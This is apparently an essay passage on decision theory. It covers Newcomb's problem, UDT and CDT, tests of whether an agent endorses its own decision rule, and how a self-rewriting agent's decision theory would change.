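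It is a large assumption in this subject that an agent's choices are independent of each other. Suppose action A earns 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does elsewhere, and action B earns 0.8 or 0.1. A is better in both cases. But if the agent makes the bad choice elsewhere when it takes A, and the good one when it takes B, it gets 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B. Newcomb's problem has this structure. In the button game, which action is best depends on what the agent does in the other round, so only exploration could help. That would require the experimenter to repeat the game many times, since an agent that chooses once can't explore.

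In *Communication & Trust*, Demski's 2025 follow-up, the agent believes that every action has some chance of disrupting her computation. This assumption replaces a special class of self-modifying actions that always work. Demski calls the follow-up an incremental improvement in *understanding trust project update*. According to his MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and uses a different model to study when one updateful logical inductor, representing human science, should trust another, representing progress in AI.

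### How much does self-endorsement show?

A bad theory can pass the test. The proof for UDT 1.1 doesn't depend on the agent picking the policy with the *highest* expected utility, and would work equally well if the agent picked the policy with the lowest. The CDT agent's successor can pass too. Once she has installed her rule about dates, she can keep judging policies by the effects they would have had from Monday onwards, which gives her no reason to change again. But she will still take both boxes whenever the predictor examined her on Sunday.

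It is also not always good for an agent to want to stay as it is. A UDT agent whose prior gives even odds to Lizard World does not want to revise that prior, however long she lives on Earth. Following Eventual Learning would correct this, but it would also make her dynamically inconsistent, so she would fail the test of self-endorsement. Anyone who thinks an agent should be able to correct a bad prior has to accept some failures of this test.

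Causal decision theorists can also deny that failing the test is a fault, since some already recommend acquiring a disposition to act in ways they consider irrational. Some environments would make any agent want to change its decision theory, such as one that keeps simulating the agent's original program after the change. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases as unfair. Causal theorists say much the same about Newcomb's problem, so the test is unlikely to persuade them.

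This question matters more to someone designing an agent that will be able to rewrite itself. If she gives it causal decision theory (CDT) and it expects to meet predictors, it won't remain a CDT agent for long. What it becomes will depend on which predictors had already examined it before it changed.
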